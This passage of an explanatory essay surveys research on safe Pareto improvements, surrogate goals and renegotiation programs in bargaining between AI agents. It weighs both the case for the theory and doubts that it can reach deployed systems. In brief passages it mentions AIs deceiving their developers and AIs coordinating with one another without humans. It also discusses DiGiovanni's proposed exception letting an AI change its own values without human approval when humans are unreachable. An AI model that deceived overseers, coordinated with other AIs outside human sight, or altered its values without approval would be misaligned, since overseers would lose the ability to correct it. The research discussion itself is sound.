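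The players keep a 5/12 chance of a crash, although they could commit never to crash, because a milder crash by itself would encourage them to dare and leave both worse off. In ordinary Chicken, a driver who dares gains 2 compared with swerving if the other swerves, and loses 10 if the other dares. In the token game the driver gains 1 or loses 5, so the ratio is the same. If the players instead changed only the crash payoff, from −9 to −2 each, a driver who dared would still gain 2 but would lose only 3. In the equilibrium in which both randomise, each would then dare 40% of the time, up from one time in six, and expect a payoff of 2.2, down from about 2.7.

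Token games can also work without payments. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) imagine two countries that dispute a sea passage opened by melting ice. The countries use lotteries between outcomes to turn each payoff v into 0.6v + 2. For example, payoffs of (5, 0) become (5, 2), which are the expected payoffs of a lottery with a two-thirds chance of (8, −1) and a one-third chance of (−1, 8).

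Commitments of this kind are easier to check than a change in what a delegate values. An observer can see whether the countries did what the lottery required, and a court or the risk to their reputations might make them comply. To know that a delegate acts on new values, the other side needs to understand well how it makes decisions, which is rarely possible when people make the decisions.

### How often SPIs exist

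To test whether such examples are rare, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 350,000 two-player games, 50,000 for each size from three to nine actions per player. They drew every payoff at random between 0 and 1 and looked for SPIs under different kinds of commitment. The table gives percentages of all the games.

| What the players can commit to | An SPI exists | Only one player can gain | Both can gain but prefer different SPIs |
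|---|---|---|---|
| A single agreed outcome | 7.5% | 0% | 2.7% |
| A single agreed outcome, with payments | 10.1% | 0% | 5.4% |
| New values for their delegates | 6.4% | 0% | 0.2% |
| New values for their delegates, with payments | 12.1% | 0% | 7.4% |
| A token game | 9.0% | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| A token game, with burning of payoffs | 10.6% | 2.6% | 3.2% |
| A token game, with payments | 46.3% | 33.0% | 8.4% |

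Token games with payments stand out, but in most of the games where they work, only one player gains. In an asymmetric version of Chicken, for example, player 1 gets 6 instead of 5 by daring when player 2 swerves, and all other payoffs are unchanged. The best SPI raises player 1's payoff from a crash from −9 to −6 and improves two other outcomes slightly, while player 2's payoffs stay the same. Player 2 therefore has no reason to refuse the SPI, but also no reason to make any effort for it. Player 1 can't offer a fixed fee either, because the fee would leave player 1 worse off in the outcome that already gives 6. If we count only games in which both players can gain, the figure for token games with payments falls from 46.3% to 13.3%, barely more than the 12.1% for delegates with new values and payments.

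Burning payoffs, where a player promises to destroy a gain, adds even less. It can sometimes enable an SPI when that gain would otherwise keep the two games from matching. But Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that if a two-player game has no SPI with an ordinary token game, burning cannot produce one that benefits both players.

The percentages also depend on how the games were generated. Most of these methods need dominated actions. These are less common in large random games, which is partly why Sauerberg and Oesterheld stopped at nine actions. SPIs could be much more or much less common in real disputes, which are not random draws. The figure for token games with payments rises to 51.6% if players also discard actions that are worse than some random mixture of other actions.

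Ordinary Chicken, without the option to concede, has no SPI under any of the commitments in the table. Every outcome except the crash has a combined payoff of 6, so in those outcomes any gain for one driver would be a loss for the other. Sauerberg and Oesterheld solve this by adding an outsider. The drivers play the token game, never crash, and promise to pay the outsider 24 if both papers read "dare". They sell this promise in advance and split the price. If each driver writes "dare" one time in six, the promise is worth 24/36, or two thirds, and each driver gains a third. The scheme fails if the drivers can make further commitments before the sale, because they could then raise the price by making a crash look more likely.

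### Why compare with the default?

An SPI is better for everyone than the default, but a player may have other options. For example, the candidate could commit her agent never to pay a blackmailer. If blackmailers believed this and left her alone, she would lose nothing, whereas under the surrogate goal she would lose $100 on average. It's then unclear why she should choose the surrogate goal, even though it improves on the default.

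Oesterheld raised this problem himself and called it a gap in the theoretical justification for SPIs. In DiGiovanni's restatement, the proofs show that the players do better with the new instructions than with the original ones, but not that the new instructions are better than all others a player might give.

One reply is to adopt the surrogate goal before making other decisions about bargaining. An agent that already has the surrogate goal can still decide to refuse all threats, and if a blackmailer then carries one out, it is more likely to be harmless. Baumann suggested the same order in 2017, so that any punishment for a tough commitment would target the surrogate goal. But the idea then depends on timing, which is one reason DiGiovanni worries about SPI lock-out.

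The other reply is to look for a transformation that improves on *any* strategy, so that the default no longer has a special role. The candidate could then choose any strategy, such as refusing all threats, and apply the SPI to it. DiGiovanni and colleagues try to do this with renegotiation.

### Renegotiating after a failure

A *renegotiation program* consists of an ordinary bargaining program, called its default, and an instruction for what to do if bargaining fails. When it meets another renegotiation program, it works out what would happen if their defaults played each other. If the result would be wasteful, each program proposes an outcome that is at least as good for both sides as that result. If the proposals match, the programs carry out the proposed outcome. Otherwise, they do what their defaults would have done. Against a program that doesn't renegotiate, a renegotiation program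 follows its default.

DiGiovanni gives an example in which two AIs, A and B, negotiate over the values of a successor. By default, A demands 50% of the influence over those values, while B demands 80% and sets off a doomsday device if A refuses. Their demands add up to 130%, so the defaults lead to catastrophe. With renegotiation, both make the same demands, but they also propose that, if they can't agree, each will try to take over without any doomsday device. They still fight, but less destructively. DiGiovanni mentions single combat as a historical precedent for SPIs, though he also sees important differences.

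This is an SPI whatever the defaults are, because the programs only replace an outcome with one that is at least as good for both. The proof doesn't need the assumptions about dominated actions or isomorphic games. The table shows how the main versions differ.

| Version | What the players change | What guarantees the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Oesterheld and Conitzer | The actions and values they give to their delegates | The two assumptions about how delegates play related games |
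| Sauerberg and Oesterheld | The game itself, which they replace with a token game | The same two assumptions about the players |
| DiGiovanni and colleagues | The programs they submit, which can now renegotiate | The design of the renegotiation programs |

Renegotiation requires programs that can read one another. Macé and colleagues acknowledge in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* that this transparency may also make aggressive commitments more credible, and so more attractive.

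### Whether each player would agree

An SPI leaves everyone better off if they all adopt it and keep their original strategies. But a player might expect others to bargain harder if they know it is willing to renegotiate. If B knows that A will agree to a contest without the doomsday device, B has less to fear from a failed negotiation and could demand 95% instead of 80%.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players never expect to lose by renegotiating if each player is certain that renegotiation won't be punished. This means that if the other program doesn't end up renegotiating with a player's program, it must treat that program exactly as it would have treated that player's default program.

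The proof has two cases. If the other program doesn't renegotiate to the same outcome as mine, then by assumption I get what my default would have got. If it does, I get at least as much. So I can add renegotiation to any program I was thinking of using and expect to do no worse. This holds even if my beliefs about the other player are otherwise mistaken.

DiGiovanni distinguishes two conditions that a player might want to check before taking part. *Participation independence* means that the other side makes the same demands it would have made if the player had not taken part. This holds automatically when the players choose their programs independently, because one player's actual choice can't affect the other's. *Foreknowledge independence* means that the other side makes the same demands it would have made if it had *known* in advance that the player wouldn't take part.

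An agent's demand could have participation independence but not foreknowledge independence. Suppose the agent demands 60% whether or not I take part, but would have demanded 50% if it had not expected me to. If I then don't take part, its higher demand could cause a conflict that would not have happened if nobody had thought of SPIs.

The same thing can happen when both sides take part. In the version of Chicken with a milder crash, each driver dares more often because they expect crashes to be mild, whatever the other driver has actually chosen. Participation independence holds, but both drivers expect to do worse than in ordinary Chicken. So the theorem shows that each player has a reason to renegotiate, given what they expect of the other, but it doesn't guarantee that the players are better off than they would be in a world without renegotiation. Researchers disagree about whether an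 SPI needs foreknowledge independence, and DiGiovanni describes his definitions of both terms as provisional.

### Choosing between SPIs

Even players who want an SPI may want different ones, which is called the SPI selection problem. In Chicken with the option to concede, the players could add 2 to each of player 1's payoffs and leave player 2's alone. This is also an SPI, because the result is isomorphic to Chicken and nobody is worse off. A player 1 who expects player 2 to swerve will prefer it to the 0.5v + 2.5 version. Player 2 can propose the reverse, and if both insist on their own version, they get no SPI and are back in ordinary Chicken.

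The random games suggest that its severity depends on the type of commitment. When the players could only give their delegates new values, they had the same favourite SPI in about 97% of the games that had one. With token games and payments, their favourites differed in 63% of the games in which both could gain, since payments also let them argue over how to divide the gains. These figures assume that both players consider every outcome equally likely and know how much each SPI is worth to the other. In practice, an SPI's worth to a player depends on private beliefs, which players may again have reasons to misrepresent.

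The problem may be less serious when failure would be a disaster. If every serious candidate for an SPI removes most of the damage, even the one a player likes least is far better than none. That gives players a good reason to compromise, but drivers in Chicken have one too and can still crash.

DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution that doesn't rely on goodwill. Each program announces a set of outcomes that it would accept in place of the failed negotiation, and the set can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome from the overlap. The players must use the same rule, but they have no reason to fight over which one, since they can adjust their sets to offset any bias in it.

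An outcome is efficient if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. The main result of DiGiovanni and colleagues is that, under their assumptions, each player is willing to accept outcomes that guarantee each player at least the lowest payoff that player could get in any efficient outcome. In Chicken this minimum is 1 for each driver, so two drivers whose default programs both dare would each get at least 1 instead of −9. In the example of the two assistants arranging a meeting, each owner would get at least 1 instead of 0.

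Such an offer from player 1 gives player 2 nothing that it couldn't have got by conceding completely, so player 2 has no reason to become more aggressive. A more generous offer might give it one. If player 1 also accepted outcomes that were better for player 2, player 2 could gain by refusing the outcomes that player 1 likes most. This is also why the theorem guarantees only the minimum. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that players may fail to agree on anything better, even if they renegotiate repeatedly.

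### The disputed beliefs

This result requires a second belief about punishment. I must be certain that if I add to my set only outcomes of the kind that secure the minimum, the other program will respond, if at all, only by accepting some of those outcomes, and won't withdraw anything it would otherwise have accepted.

DiGiovanni reports two objections to the beliefs that the theorems require. One is that agents may not respond to the details of each other's programs, because they might fear that a counterpart could exploit a detailed response. They might instead respond only to a crude fact, such as whether the other side uses SPIs at all. An agent that refuses to use SPIs might then bargain harder against everyone who uses them.

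The other objection is that the published algorithm offers the minimum to any program that uses the same general procedure, however aggressively it renegotiates, so such a program has little to lose by asking for more. DiGiovanni thinks that offering the minimum only to programs that don't do this would probably fix the problem, but he has not yet confirmed it formally.

The theorems also assume that the players commit simultaneously. DiGiovanni says unpublished work suggests that the main argument holds without this assumption, though a player who moves first might influence the other's choice, and he wants to check this more carefully.

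Finally, each side must be able to verify what the other's program *would* have done in response to different programs. Otherwise, A can't tell whether B would have demanded 80% anyway. B might avoid this requirement by giving its AI a surrogate goal and then leaving all the bargaining to it, because A would only need to verify the change of goal. Whether that is enough is still an open question in DiGiovanni's agenda.

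## The case for theory that does not depend on how AI is built

Program equilibrium and safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) depend on conditions that future AI systems may not meet. Some proponents still want to develop the theory now, partly because results about players, options and payoffs shouldn't become obsolete when the technology changes.

### What "architecture-agnostic" can mean

Someone who calls a theorem architecture-agnostic might mean that it will stay true whatever AI turns out to be like, that future AI systems will meet its assumptions, or that knowing the theorem will change what somebody does. These claims are easy to confuse, but they need very different evidence.

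It is a theorem that a pair of copy-checking programs is a program equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma. No discovery about neural networks could refute it, and it would still be true if nobody ever built an advanced AI. The same is true of every theorem, so this permanence is no reason to prefer game theory to other mathematics.

Whether real systems will meet the assumptions may well depend on their design, since a neural network is much harder to read than a short script.

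Even if the assumptions hold, the theorem may change nothing, because AIs might find the same strategy by themselves or developers might never hear of the theorem. If the assumptions don't hold, the theorem could still change an AI's behaviour and make the AI less safe. For example, the AI might read a rival's code, prove that the code cooperates, and cooperate in return, while the rival's owner is actually running different code.

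So the dispute is about whether the assumptions will hold and whether anyone will act differently because of the results.

### Who appeals to robustness

Critch and Krueger make this case most explicitly. They want concepts that stay useful however AI develops, so they count any collection of automated decision-making units as an AI system, whether or not it behaves like an agent. Their central concept is "prepotent" AI, whose deployment would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, in a way that humans couldn't stop. They avoid starting from superintelligence, partly because the usual arguments about it seem to assume that AI approximates a rational agent.

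But Critch and Krueger make this argument for their general concepts. They give a different reason for studying open-source game theory. A computer can keep a perfect log of an AI's internal states, so AIs are in principle open to inspection in a way that people aren't. Yet theorists had done very little work on what happens when one agent can partly or fully inspect another. Critch and Krueger wanted to know, for instance, whether a powerful AI could learn to deceive its own developers. They don't rank this research above their other 28 directions, and they warn that it could do harm if people used it to help AIs coordinate with one another without developing comparable methods that include humans.

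Clifton's agenda makes a broader but weaker claim. In its preface, the Center on Long-Term Risk called the agenda's questions beneficial under a range of moral views and beliefs about how AI will develop. The agenda therefore keeps much of its discussion abstract, and it considers both unified agents and people who use powerful but narrow tools. It also has a section on contemporary AI architectures. It leaves open whether theoretical research of this kind would influence AI governance.

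Elsewhere "robust" has a different meaning. When the Center on Long-Term Risk called more cooperative AI "robustly valuable" for everybody who wants to shape the long-run future, it meant that people with different values should all want it. DiGiovanni calls SPIs unusually robust because they help regardless of which strategies the parties start with and what they consider fair. Both claims could be true even if only one kind of AI could use the methods.

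*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) starts from the problems of cooperation. It calls for research to build machines with the capabilities that cooperation needs, such as understanding, communication and the ability to make commitments, and tools that help groups of people and machines cooperate. The Centre for the Governance of AI's summary says that much AI research has tried to make individual agents more intelligent, and that the time is right to work on the "social intelligence" of groups too. This is at least as good a reason to experiment with current models as to prove theorems.

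### Why good individual agents may not be enough

*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) argues that AI systems will interact more often and with higher stakes, and that giving each system good goals won't be enough to make the interactions go well. Its example is two AI agents that jointly provide a service. Each agent chooses a quality from 0 to 7 for its part, and the service is only as good as the worse part. Humanity and the agents all want the service to be as good as possible, but an agent also gets a bonus of 4 if its quality is lower than the other's, or 2 if they choose the same quality.

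If both choose 7, each gets 9, but an agent that switches to 6 gets 10 (6 + 4). The other then gains by going down to 5, and so on. In the only equilibrium, both choose 0, so each gets 2 and the service is worthless. The same bonus of 4 would ruin a service with a thousand quality levels, even though it would be tiny compared with what the agents and humanity both want.

This argument doesn't depend on how the agents are built, but it assumes that each pursues its own payoff, including the bonus. Conitzer and Oesterheld say that typical learning algorithms would end up at the bad equilibrium. A company that ran both agents could remove the bonus, but rival owners can't do so as easily. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that the same game could describe two agents that each serve a different group of people perfectly.

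The example shows a problem, but it doesn't show that the solution is for agents to read each other's code. Conitzer and Oesterheld also discuss repeated play and a kind of disarmament in which players take turns giving up options and check each other's progress.

### Whether any advanced agent could make commitments

The best reason to expect AIs of many designs to meet the assumptions is that an AI can make a credible commitment without being readable itself. DiGiovanni's example is an AI that deploys subagents bound to instructions that others can audit. A shipping company's AI negotiating over a berth in a port, for instance, could write a 50-line program to do the negotiating and show that program to the other side. Any AI that can write a program and hand a decision over to it could do the same, even if its own workings are obscure.

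Conitzer and Oesterheld add that software can be copied and simulated. In their example, player 1 can give player 2 $10, which is tripled to $30, and player 2 can then return any part of it. Normally, player 2 has no reason to return anything, so player 1 gives nothing. But if both players are AIs and player 1 can simulate player 2 before deciding, then player 2 might be in the simulation when it seems to have received $30. If it returns nothing there, player 1 will give the real player 2 nothing. So it has a reason to return, say, $15, which would leave both players better off. Player 1 only has to run player 2, which is possible even if nobody understands how player 2 works.

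Both methods depend on control and access. The shipping company must be unable to overrule the port program, and the simulation requires a faithful copy, which player 2's owner may refuse to hand over. Whether an AI has this control and access depends on its owner, the hardware and perhaps the law, so it doesn't gain them just by becoming more capable.

AIs that can commit may still use that ability badly. Conitzer and Oesterheld cite experiments in which standard learning algorithms learned mutual defection in program games, even though such games have cooperative equilibria. This supports the case for theory, because someone may have to steer the agents towards a good equilibrium. But Conitzer and Oesterheld admit that program equilibrium "sidesteps" how an agent should learn or reason, since it assumes that the people who choose the programs are rational. They would like a theory for the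 agents themselves, ideally one that leads to a system that discovers cooperative programs on its own.

### Bargaining without a shared idea of fairness

Another argument is specific to SPIs. AIs could still come into conflict even if their developers made them fair, because there are several reasonable definitions of fairness. Suppose AIs A and B must divide 100 hours on a supercomputer. A could use all of them, B could use at most 50, and neither gets any without an agreement. The Nash bargaining solution picks the division with the largest product of the two gains, which is 50 hours each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get, which is about 67 hours for A and 33 for B. If A insists on Kalai–Smorodinsky and B insists on Nash, they demand about 117 hours between them.

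With an SPI, they don't have to settle this disagreement. If they would otherwise sabotage the computer when negotiations fail, they could keep their demands and agree only to leave it idle instead. DiGiovanni sees this as a major advantage because he thinks even advanced AIs might fail to agree on what is fair.

He also argues that the main SPIs preserve bargaining power, which avoids two ways an attempt to reduce conflict could backfire. If the attempt led an AI to demand more, its demands would be more likely to clash with others', and if it led the AI to demand less, others could exploit it.

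The SPI selection problem weakens the argument about fairness. DiGiovanni says the argument about bargaining power holds only "all else equal", because AIs might demand more once they know SPIs are available. He compares this to moral hazard, where people take more risks because they have insurance.

Requiring foreknowledge independence would be one safeguard against this. The Center on Long-Term Risk also lists among its research a 2026 post on why an agent might prefer to opt out, which names signalling aggressiveness as one obstacle.

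### The small size of the field

Conitzer and Oesterheld say their agenda as a whole has been little studied. If so, an extra researcher could have an unusually large effect. The 2020 paper by Dafoe and colleagues offers some precedent, since GovAI credits it with the creation of the Cooperative AI Foundation.

But a field can be small because people have considered it and decided other work matters more. The Alignment Newsletter, which summarised AI safety research, commented on the Center on Long-Term Risk's preface and agreed that Clifton's agenda made sense for people who think risks of astronomical suffering far outweigh the risk of extinction. For others, it rated technical work on AI systems that don't care about humans as more promising, because it considered that failure more likely and easier to address directly. It added that the agenda might be quite important for strategy research.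 So the field's small size strengthens the case only for someone who already thinks the work is important and progress is possible.

### The lock-out argument

None of these arguments is a reason to do the work now if later AIs could do it better. DiGiovanni concedes that AIs advanced enough to cause a catastrophe will likely use SPIs by default. But he thinks this is "arguably not overwhelmingly likely", because early AIs or the people in charge of them might close off the option by mistake.

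*Incentive lock-out* happens when the AIs could still carry out an SPI but an earlier decision has removed someone's reason to agree to it. The order of decisions may matter. Suppose a company plans to give its AI a surrogate goal next year. The company already knows threats will then do it less harm, so it instructs the AI never to accept less than 80% in a negotiation. Its rivals now face a tougher opponent because of the surrogate goal and may refuse to go along with it. If the AI had adopted the surrogate goal first and then chosen its own demands, it would have cared about the threats those demands could provoke, and so had less reason to raise them. Who commits first might also matter, in which case a party could lose the opportunity by waiting.

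*Implementation lock-out* happens when an AI can't carry out an SPI at all. For example, an AI might build a successor that must demand 60% of a resource and fight if refused, with no less harmful fallback. Ways of thinking might also persist without any explicit commitment. DiGiovanni notes that attitudes to decision theory don't correct themselves, so early AIs or people could influence whether later AIs see a reason to use SPIs.

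SPIs could also remain possible but come too late, after a conflict has begun. DiGiovanni credits this worry to Oesterheld and Sauerberg but gives it less emphasis, because asking developers to keep an option open is less controversial than asking them to make SPIs a priority.

### The rule about changing values

In DiGiovanni's example of implementation lock-out, developers who haven't thought much about surrogate goals try to prevent misalignment by strictly forbidding their AI to change its values without human approval. A war between AIs then wipes out humanity, and the AI can no longer adopt a surrogate goal because nobody is left to approve it. DiGiovanni suggests making an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't check in with humans.

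This rule does damage only if several things go wrong. The humans must disappear before they have approved a surrogate goal, and the AI must keep obeying them afterwards. The AI must also still care about something that others could threaten, and have no other SPI available. The last condition is doubtful, because the AI could adopt a concession-equivalent policy, which changes only how it responds to threats, or renegotiate after a failure. Whether the rule forbids either option depends on how the AI interprets the word "values".

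Everyone in this example is already dead, so it will matter mainly to people who, like the Center on Long-Term Risk, worry about what happens to other minds afterwards. It is easier to imagine a crisis in which the AIs must settle a dispute within minutes while the person who could approve a surrogate goal is asleep.

The exception could also be risky because the AI would have to judge whether a new goal is a harmless surrogate and whether humans are out of reach. Developers who write such a rule presumably don't trust the AI to make judgements of this kind. DiGiovanni thinks the added risk of misalignment would be minimal. Developers who disagree could approve one surrogate goal in advance, which would leave much less to the AI's judgement.

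### How likely and how preventable lock-out is

DiGiovanni's examples show that lock-out could happen, but he does not estimate how likely it is. Suppose, for illustration, that AIs use an SPI by default in 90% of the cases where one would prevent a catastrophe, that lock-out causes half of the failures, and that research done now could prevent one lock-out in ten. Research would then raise the figure from 90% to 90.5%. If the catastrophe could kill everyone or cause suffering on an astronomical scale, that half a percentage point might be well worth the salaries of a few researchers. But the gain shrinks quickly if lock-out is rarer than this, or if later AIs can undo it.

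Some kinds of lock-out would be easy to prevent. Once someone notices an oversight like the missing exception, one sentence can fix it. DiGiovanni wants to collect scenarios and turn them into a checklist of risk factors for people and AIs to consult, and he mentions adding good material about SPIs to training data. He also plans to test current models for lock-out mistakes, write a pitch to AI companies and prepare to use AI research assistants.

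A race to commit would be much harder to stop. An AI that understands SPIs may still lock in its demand if it believes a rival may be about to do the same. DiGiovanni acknowledges that most of the risk might come from races like this, which a checklist would do little to prevent. Or most of it might come from mistakes that people and AIs would avoid if they knew more about SPIs, which would make the checklist unnecessary.

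Attempts to prevent lock-out could also do harm by excessively delaying commitments that would support SPIs, according to the version of the agenda that the Center on Long-Term Risk posted on the EA Forum. With the numbers above, an intervention would lose its whole benefit if it caused such a delay in one case in 200 and each delay meant that the AIs failed to use an SPI. This is one reason DiGiovanni wants to target narrow, unambiguous mistakes rather than change how AIs bargain in general.

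The lock-out argument explains better than the others why knowing the theory might change what someone does, because it identifies developers who are writing rules for their AIs now. But it depends on what those rules contain, whether later systems inherit them and how much authority companies give their AIs. So even though the theorems may hold for any architecture, the case for working on them urgently depends on how companies build and use AI.

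## The case that the results have no route into real systems

Companies will use these results only if specific people take specific steps, and critics doubt that they will. Surrogate goals are a good test of this doubt because one side can adopt a surrogate goal without the other's agreement. If even surrogate goals can't reach deployed systems, renegotiation programs are less likely to, because both sides must adopt them.

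### From the theory to a deployed agent

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that negotiates for its customers, and one of them is the candidate whom the blackmailer threatened with attack adverts. The company could protect her by making the agent care about burnt money, but only if all of the following happen.

| What has to happen | Who has to act | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The company hears of surrogate goals | Researchers who know the theory, and staff who decide how to train the agent | Very few people work on the theory |
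| It judges the change safe | Safety staff, lawyers and managers | The change adds a goal that nobody wants for its own sake |
| It builds the goal in | Engineers | The agent must treat the two kinds of threat alike, even in unfamiliar cases |
| The goal survives later training | Everyone who updates the agent | Later training may reward the agent for ignoring harmless threats |
| Blackmailers believe in the goal | The company, auditors and the blackmailers | A company could fake the goal |
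| Blackmailers switch to the new threat, and nobody bargains harder | Blackmailers, the customer and the company | Each side has private information and reasons to change its demands |

No single step looks hopeless, but arguing that each is possible isn't enough, because all six have to succeed. If, for illustration, each had a 70% chance of success once the earlier ones had succeeded, all six would succeed only about 12% of the time. At 90% each, the figure would be 53%.

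Few people are available to tell companies about the idea. The post *Announcing the Safe Pareto Improvements (SPI) Fundamentals* puts all work on SPIs at about 2.5 full-time jobs. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* describes a February workshop on how AI companies might make SPIs more likely, and a four-week course planned for August to bring in more people. The update also says that the Center's "very limited capacity" is holding up progress.

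A company that does hear of surrogate goals may not like them, because its safety staff try to keep strange goals out of their models and would now have to put one in. The company would also have to explain to the candidate why her agent paid a stranger $200 to stop him from burning $95 of his own money. The explanation is that the agent would otherwise have faced a threat of attack adverts, but the candidate wouldn't have seen that threat because it was never made.

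Researchers have already tested ways to build a surrogate goal into agents based on language models, but later training could remove it. If the company trains the agent on simulated negotiations and rewards it for protecting the customer's money and reputation, an agent that pays to stop money from being burnt will score worse than one that refuses. The training therefore pushes the agent to drop the surrogate goal. The trainers could correct for this, but only if they know about the goal and still want it.

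A surrogate goal can work only if blackmailers believe it is real. Baumann points out that people learn what an agent values largely by watching what it does. An agent that often goes out of its way to avoid death, for example, probably cares about survival. But a good surrogate goal shouldn't interfere with the agent's ordinary work, so the agent's behavior gives little evidence of it. The agent could waste some resources on the surrogate goal to make it convincing. Alternatively, the developers could make the agent's goals visible to everyone, but it is unclear whether they could do this with a neural network.

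### What only the threatener knows

Even a blackmailer who believes the surrogate goal is real might threaten the original one, perhaps because he can get adverts cheaply from a friend or wants a reputation for ruining people who refuse to pay. Baumann (2019) built a small model of this problem in *Surrogate goals and private information*.

In the model, the target first decides whether to pay an amount R. If the target refuses, the threatener decides whether to carry out the threat, which would cost the target T. If both sides know that he would lose by carrying it out, he won't, so the target can safely refuse. The threat can work if the target is unsure of θ, the threatener's own payoff from carrying it out. He will carry it out if θ is at least zero, so the target pays if R is less than T times the probability that he will. With R = $200 and T = $1,000, the candidate should pay if she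 thinks this probability is above 20%.

A surrogate goal lets the threatener target either the original goal or the surrogate, with payoffs θ_O and θ_S respectively. He chooses the surrogate if θ_S is greater than θ_O. If he carries out his threat with probability p, the surrogate goal saves the target p × T × P(θ_S > θ_O) on average, where the last term is the probability that he chooses the surrogate.

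But a threatener who loses less by carrying out a threat can also hold out for more money. Baumann assumes that the two sides reach the Nash bargaining solution. The payment then rises by α(θ_S − θ_O)/2 whenever θ_S is greater than θ_O, where α is the credibility of the threat, between 0 and 1.

In his example, both payoffs follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. The average is 0 for θ_O and μ for θ_S, so a higher μ makes the surrogate goal more attractive to threaten. The table applies his formulas with α = 1. The last two columns subtract the bargaining loss from the savings, first for a mild threat (pT = 1) and then for a severe one (pT = 10).

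| μ | Chance that he threatens the surrogate | Bargaining loss | Net gain, mild threat | Net gain, severe threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.28 | 0.22 | 4.7 |
| 1 | 76% | 0.60 | 0.16 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 92% | 1.03 | −0.10 | 8.2 |
| 3 | 98% | 1.50 | −0.52 | 8.3 |

At μ = 0, the surrogate threat is no more attractive on average than the original, but the target still loses some bargaining power because the threatener can pick whichever threat suits him. This surrogate goal also deflects only half the threats. To deflect nearly all of them, the target must make itself noticeably more attractive to threaten. Without private information, a tiny concession would be enough, like the $5 difference between the blackmailer's two threats.

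Baumann concludes that for some threats, no version of the surrogate goal may be worth adopting. For very damaging threats, the benefit could still be much larger than the cost. This helps proponents, who worry most about those threats. But the model assumes that the surrogate goal is perfectly credible. A developer would also have to choose something like μ in advance, without knowing who will threaten the agent or what their costs will be.

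### Bargaining harder because conflict is safer

Vojtěch Kovařík, who studied SPIs with funding from the Center on Long-Term Risk, raised a different problem in 2021. The theory usually assumes that the principals have already chosen their representatives and only have to decide whether to replace some bad outcomes with better ones. Kovařík compares this to a fairy who arrives after the representatives have left and offers a magical contract that nobody expected. Real principals would know about the contract in advance, which could change how they choose or instruct their representatives.

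His example is a merchant whose caravan must pass some bandits. By default, the bandits ambush the caravan with weapons, the caravan gives in, and some of the goods get trampled. Under the SPI, the bandits come unarmed and the caravan treats them as if they were armed. The merchant's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Bandits bring weapons | Bandits come unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| **Merchant tells the caravan to give in** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
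| **Merchant tells the caravan to resist** | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

If the caravan gives in whether or not the bandits are armed, the SPI raises both payoffs from 3 to 4. But a merchant who expects unarmed bandits gets 9 by telling the caravan to resist. So in the only equilibrium, the caravan resists and the bandits come unarmed, which leaves the bandits with −1. If the bandits can visibly commit to bringing weapons, the merchant does best to have the caravan give in, and both sides get 3 again.

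The same incentives can leave both sides worse off when the merchant depends on the people who lose. Suppose the bandits are instead rangers who keep the forest clear of monsters and could earn 1 doing something else. The rangers leave, the road becomes dangerous and the merchant stops trading. The merchant then gets 0 and the rangers get 1, where both had 3 before anyone thought of SPIs.

This can happen without anyone planning it. Suppose 90% of bandits come unarmed when they meet a caravan that uses the SPI. A caravan that always resists gets 7.9 on average (0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 2), while one that always gives in gets 3.9 (0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 3). Merchants who keep hiring the most profitable caravans will end up with ones that resist. A company that keeps whichever version of its AI agent earns the most could accidentally select one that bargains harder, and an auditor would find no instruction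 to do so.

Oesterheld replied that he and others who work on SPIs already knew of this problem. In a passage that DiGiovanni quotes when discussing foreknowledge independence, Oesterheld agrees that it would be a problem if he planned to give an AI a surrogate goal in 20 years and made many other decisions differently in the meantime. But he thinks the assumption is realistic in some cases, such as when an agent changes its own goals immediately and so makes all its later decisions with the new goals. The assumption may also hold for an isolated dispute.

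For example, two people in a dispute could each hire a lawyer and sign a contract that pays the lawyer only according to how well the lawyer does in the milder version of the dispute. The lawyers may know that their clients don't really care about the substitute threats in that version, but they still have a financial reason to bargain as if the clients did, and to ignore a client who begs them never to give in.

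Oesterheld concedes that the contract might lead the clients to hire more aggressive lawyers, though he doubts that they could easily tell how aggressive a lawyer is. Kovařík suspects people are better at this than they realise. Judging aggressiveness would in any case be much easier with AI agents, since a company could run 100 versions against simulated opponents and pick the toughest.

Another participant in their discussion suggested that the caravan could work out how often it would resist if every bandit were armed, and commit to resisting just as often when they aren't. Kovařík agreed this would solve the problem but had no idea how to make such a commitment. A world in which nobody had invented SPIs might differ in so many ways that it's unclear what the merchant would have done there. He thought the commitment might be more realistic for a very advanced AI.

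Kovařík still did not call SPIs useless. His "wild guess" was a 75% chance that they would turn out to be a new description of informal methods people already use, with similar benefits and limits. The problem is still open. The 2026 post on opting out, listed in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research overview*, names the incentive to make higher demands as another obstacle.

### The missing scenarios

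When the SPI agenda appeared on an online forum in 2026, Kovařík asked for a list of scenarios in which SPIs should help if most of the agenda were already finished. He said he had thought about SPIs a lot but had always put other research first, because he couldn't find good enough ways to make progress. DiGiovanni agreed that concrete scenarios were important, but wasn't sure what Kovařík had in mind and asked for an example.

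Most of the agenda's examples involve powerful AIs that fight over resources or over the values of a successor. These examples illustrate the theory well, but a developer can't tell from them which product to change. A more useful scenario would specify whose agents are in dispute, what each could destroy, what each could check about the other, and who could have changed the agents beforehand.

Another commenter asked how researchers could learn anything from tests on current models about how far more powerful AIs will bargain. This commenter thought the whole line of research was "in the weeds" and wished the Center would work on something with a clearer benefit, since so few people do conceptual work on AI alignment. DiGiovanni answered that AI safety researchers often study current systems to prepare for dangerous ones, and he didn't see why this should work less well for SPIs. He added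 that he had written the agenda for readers who already shared the Center's priorities and didn't expect its introduction to convince others by itself.

DiGiovanni is right that the method is common, but it's easier to justify when the results are useful straight away. If a test shows that a current model helps criminals, its developer has a reason to fix the model even if later models turn out very different. Few current models bargain under serious threats, so mistakes about SPIs matter much less today, and the value of testing for them depends more on whether the results carry over to later models. He also expects that clear mistakes may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts.

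### Theory or experiments first

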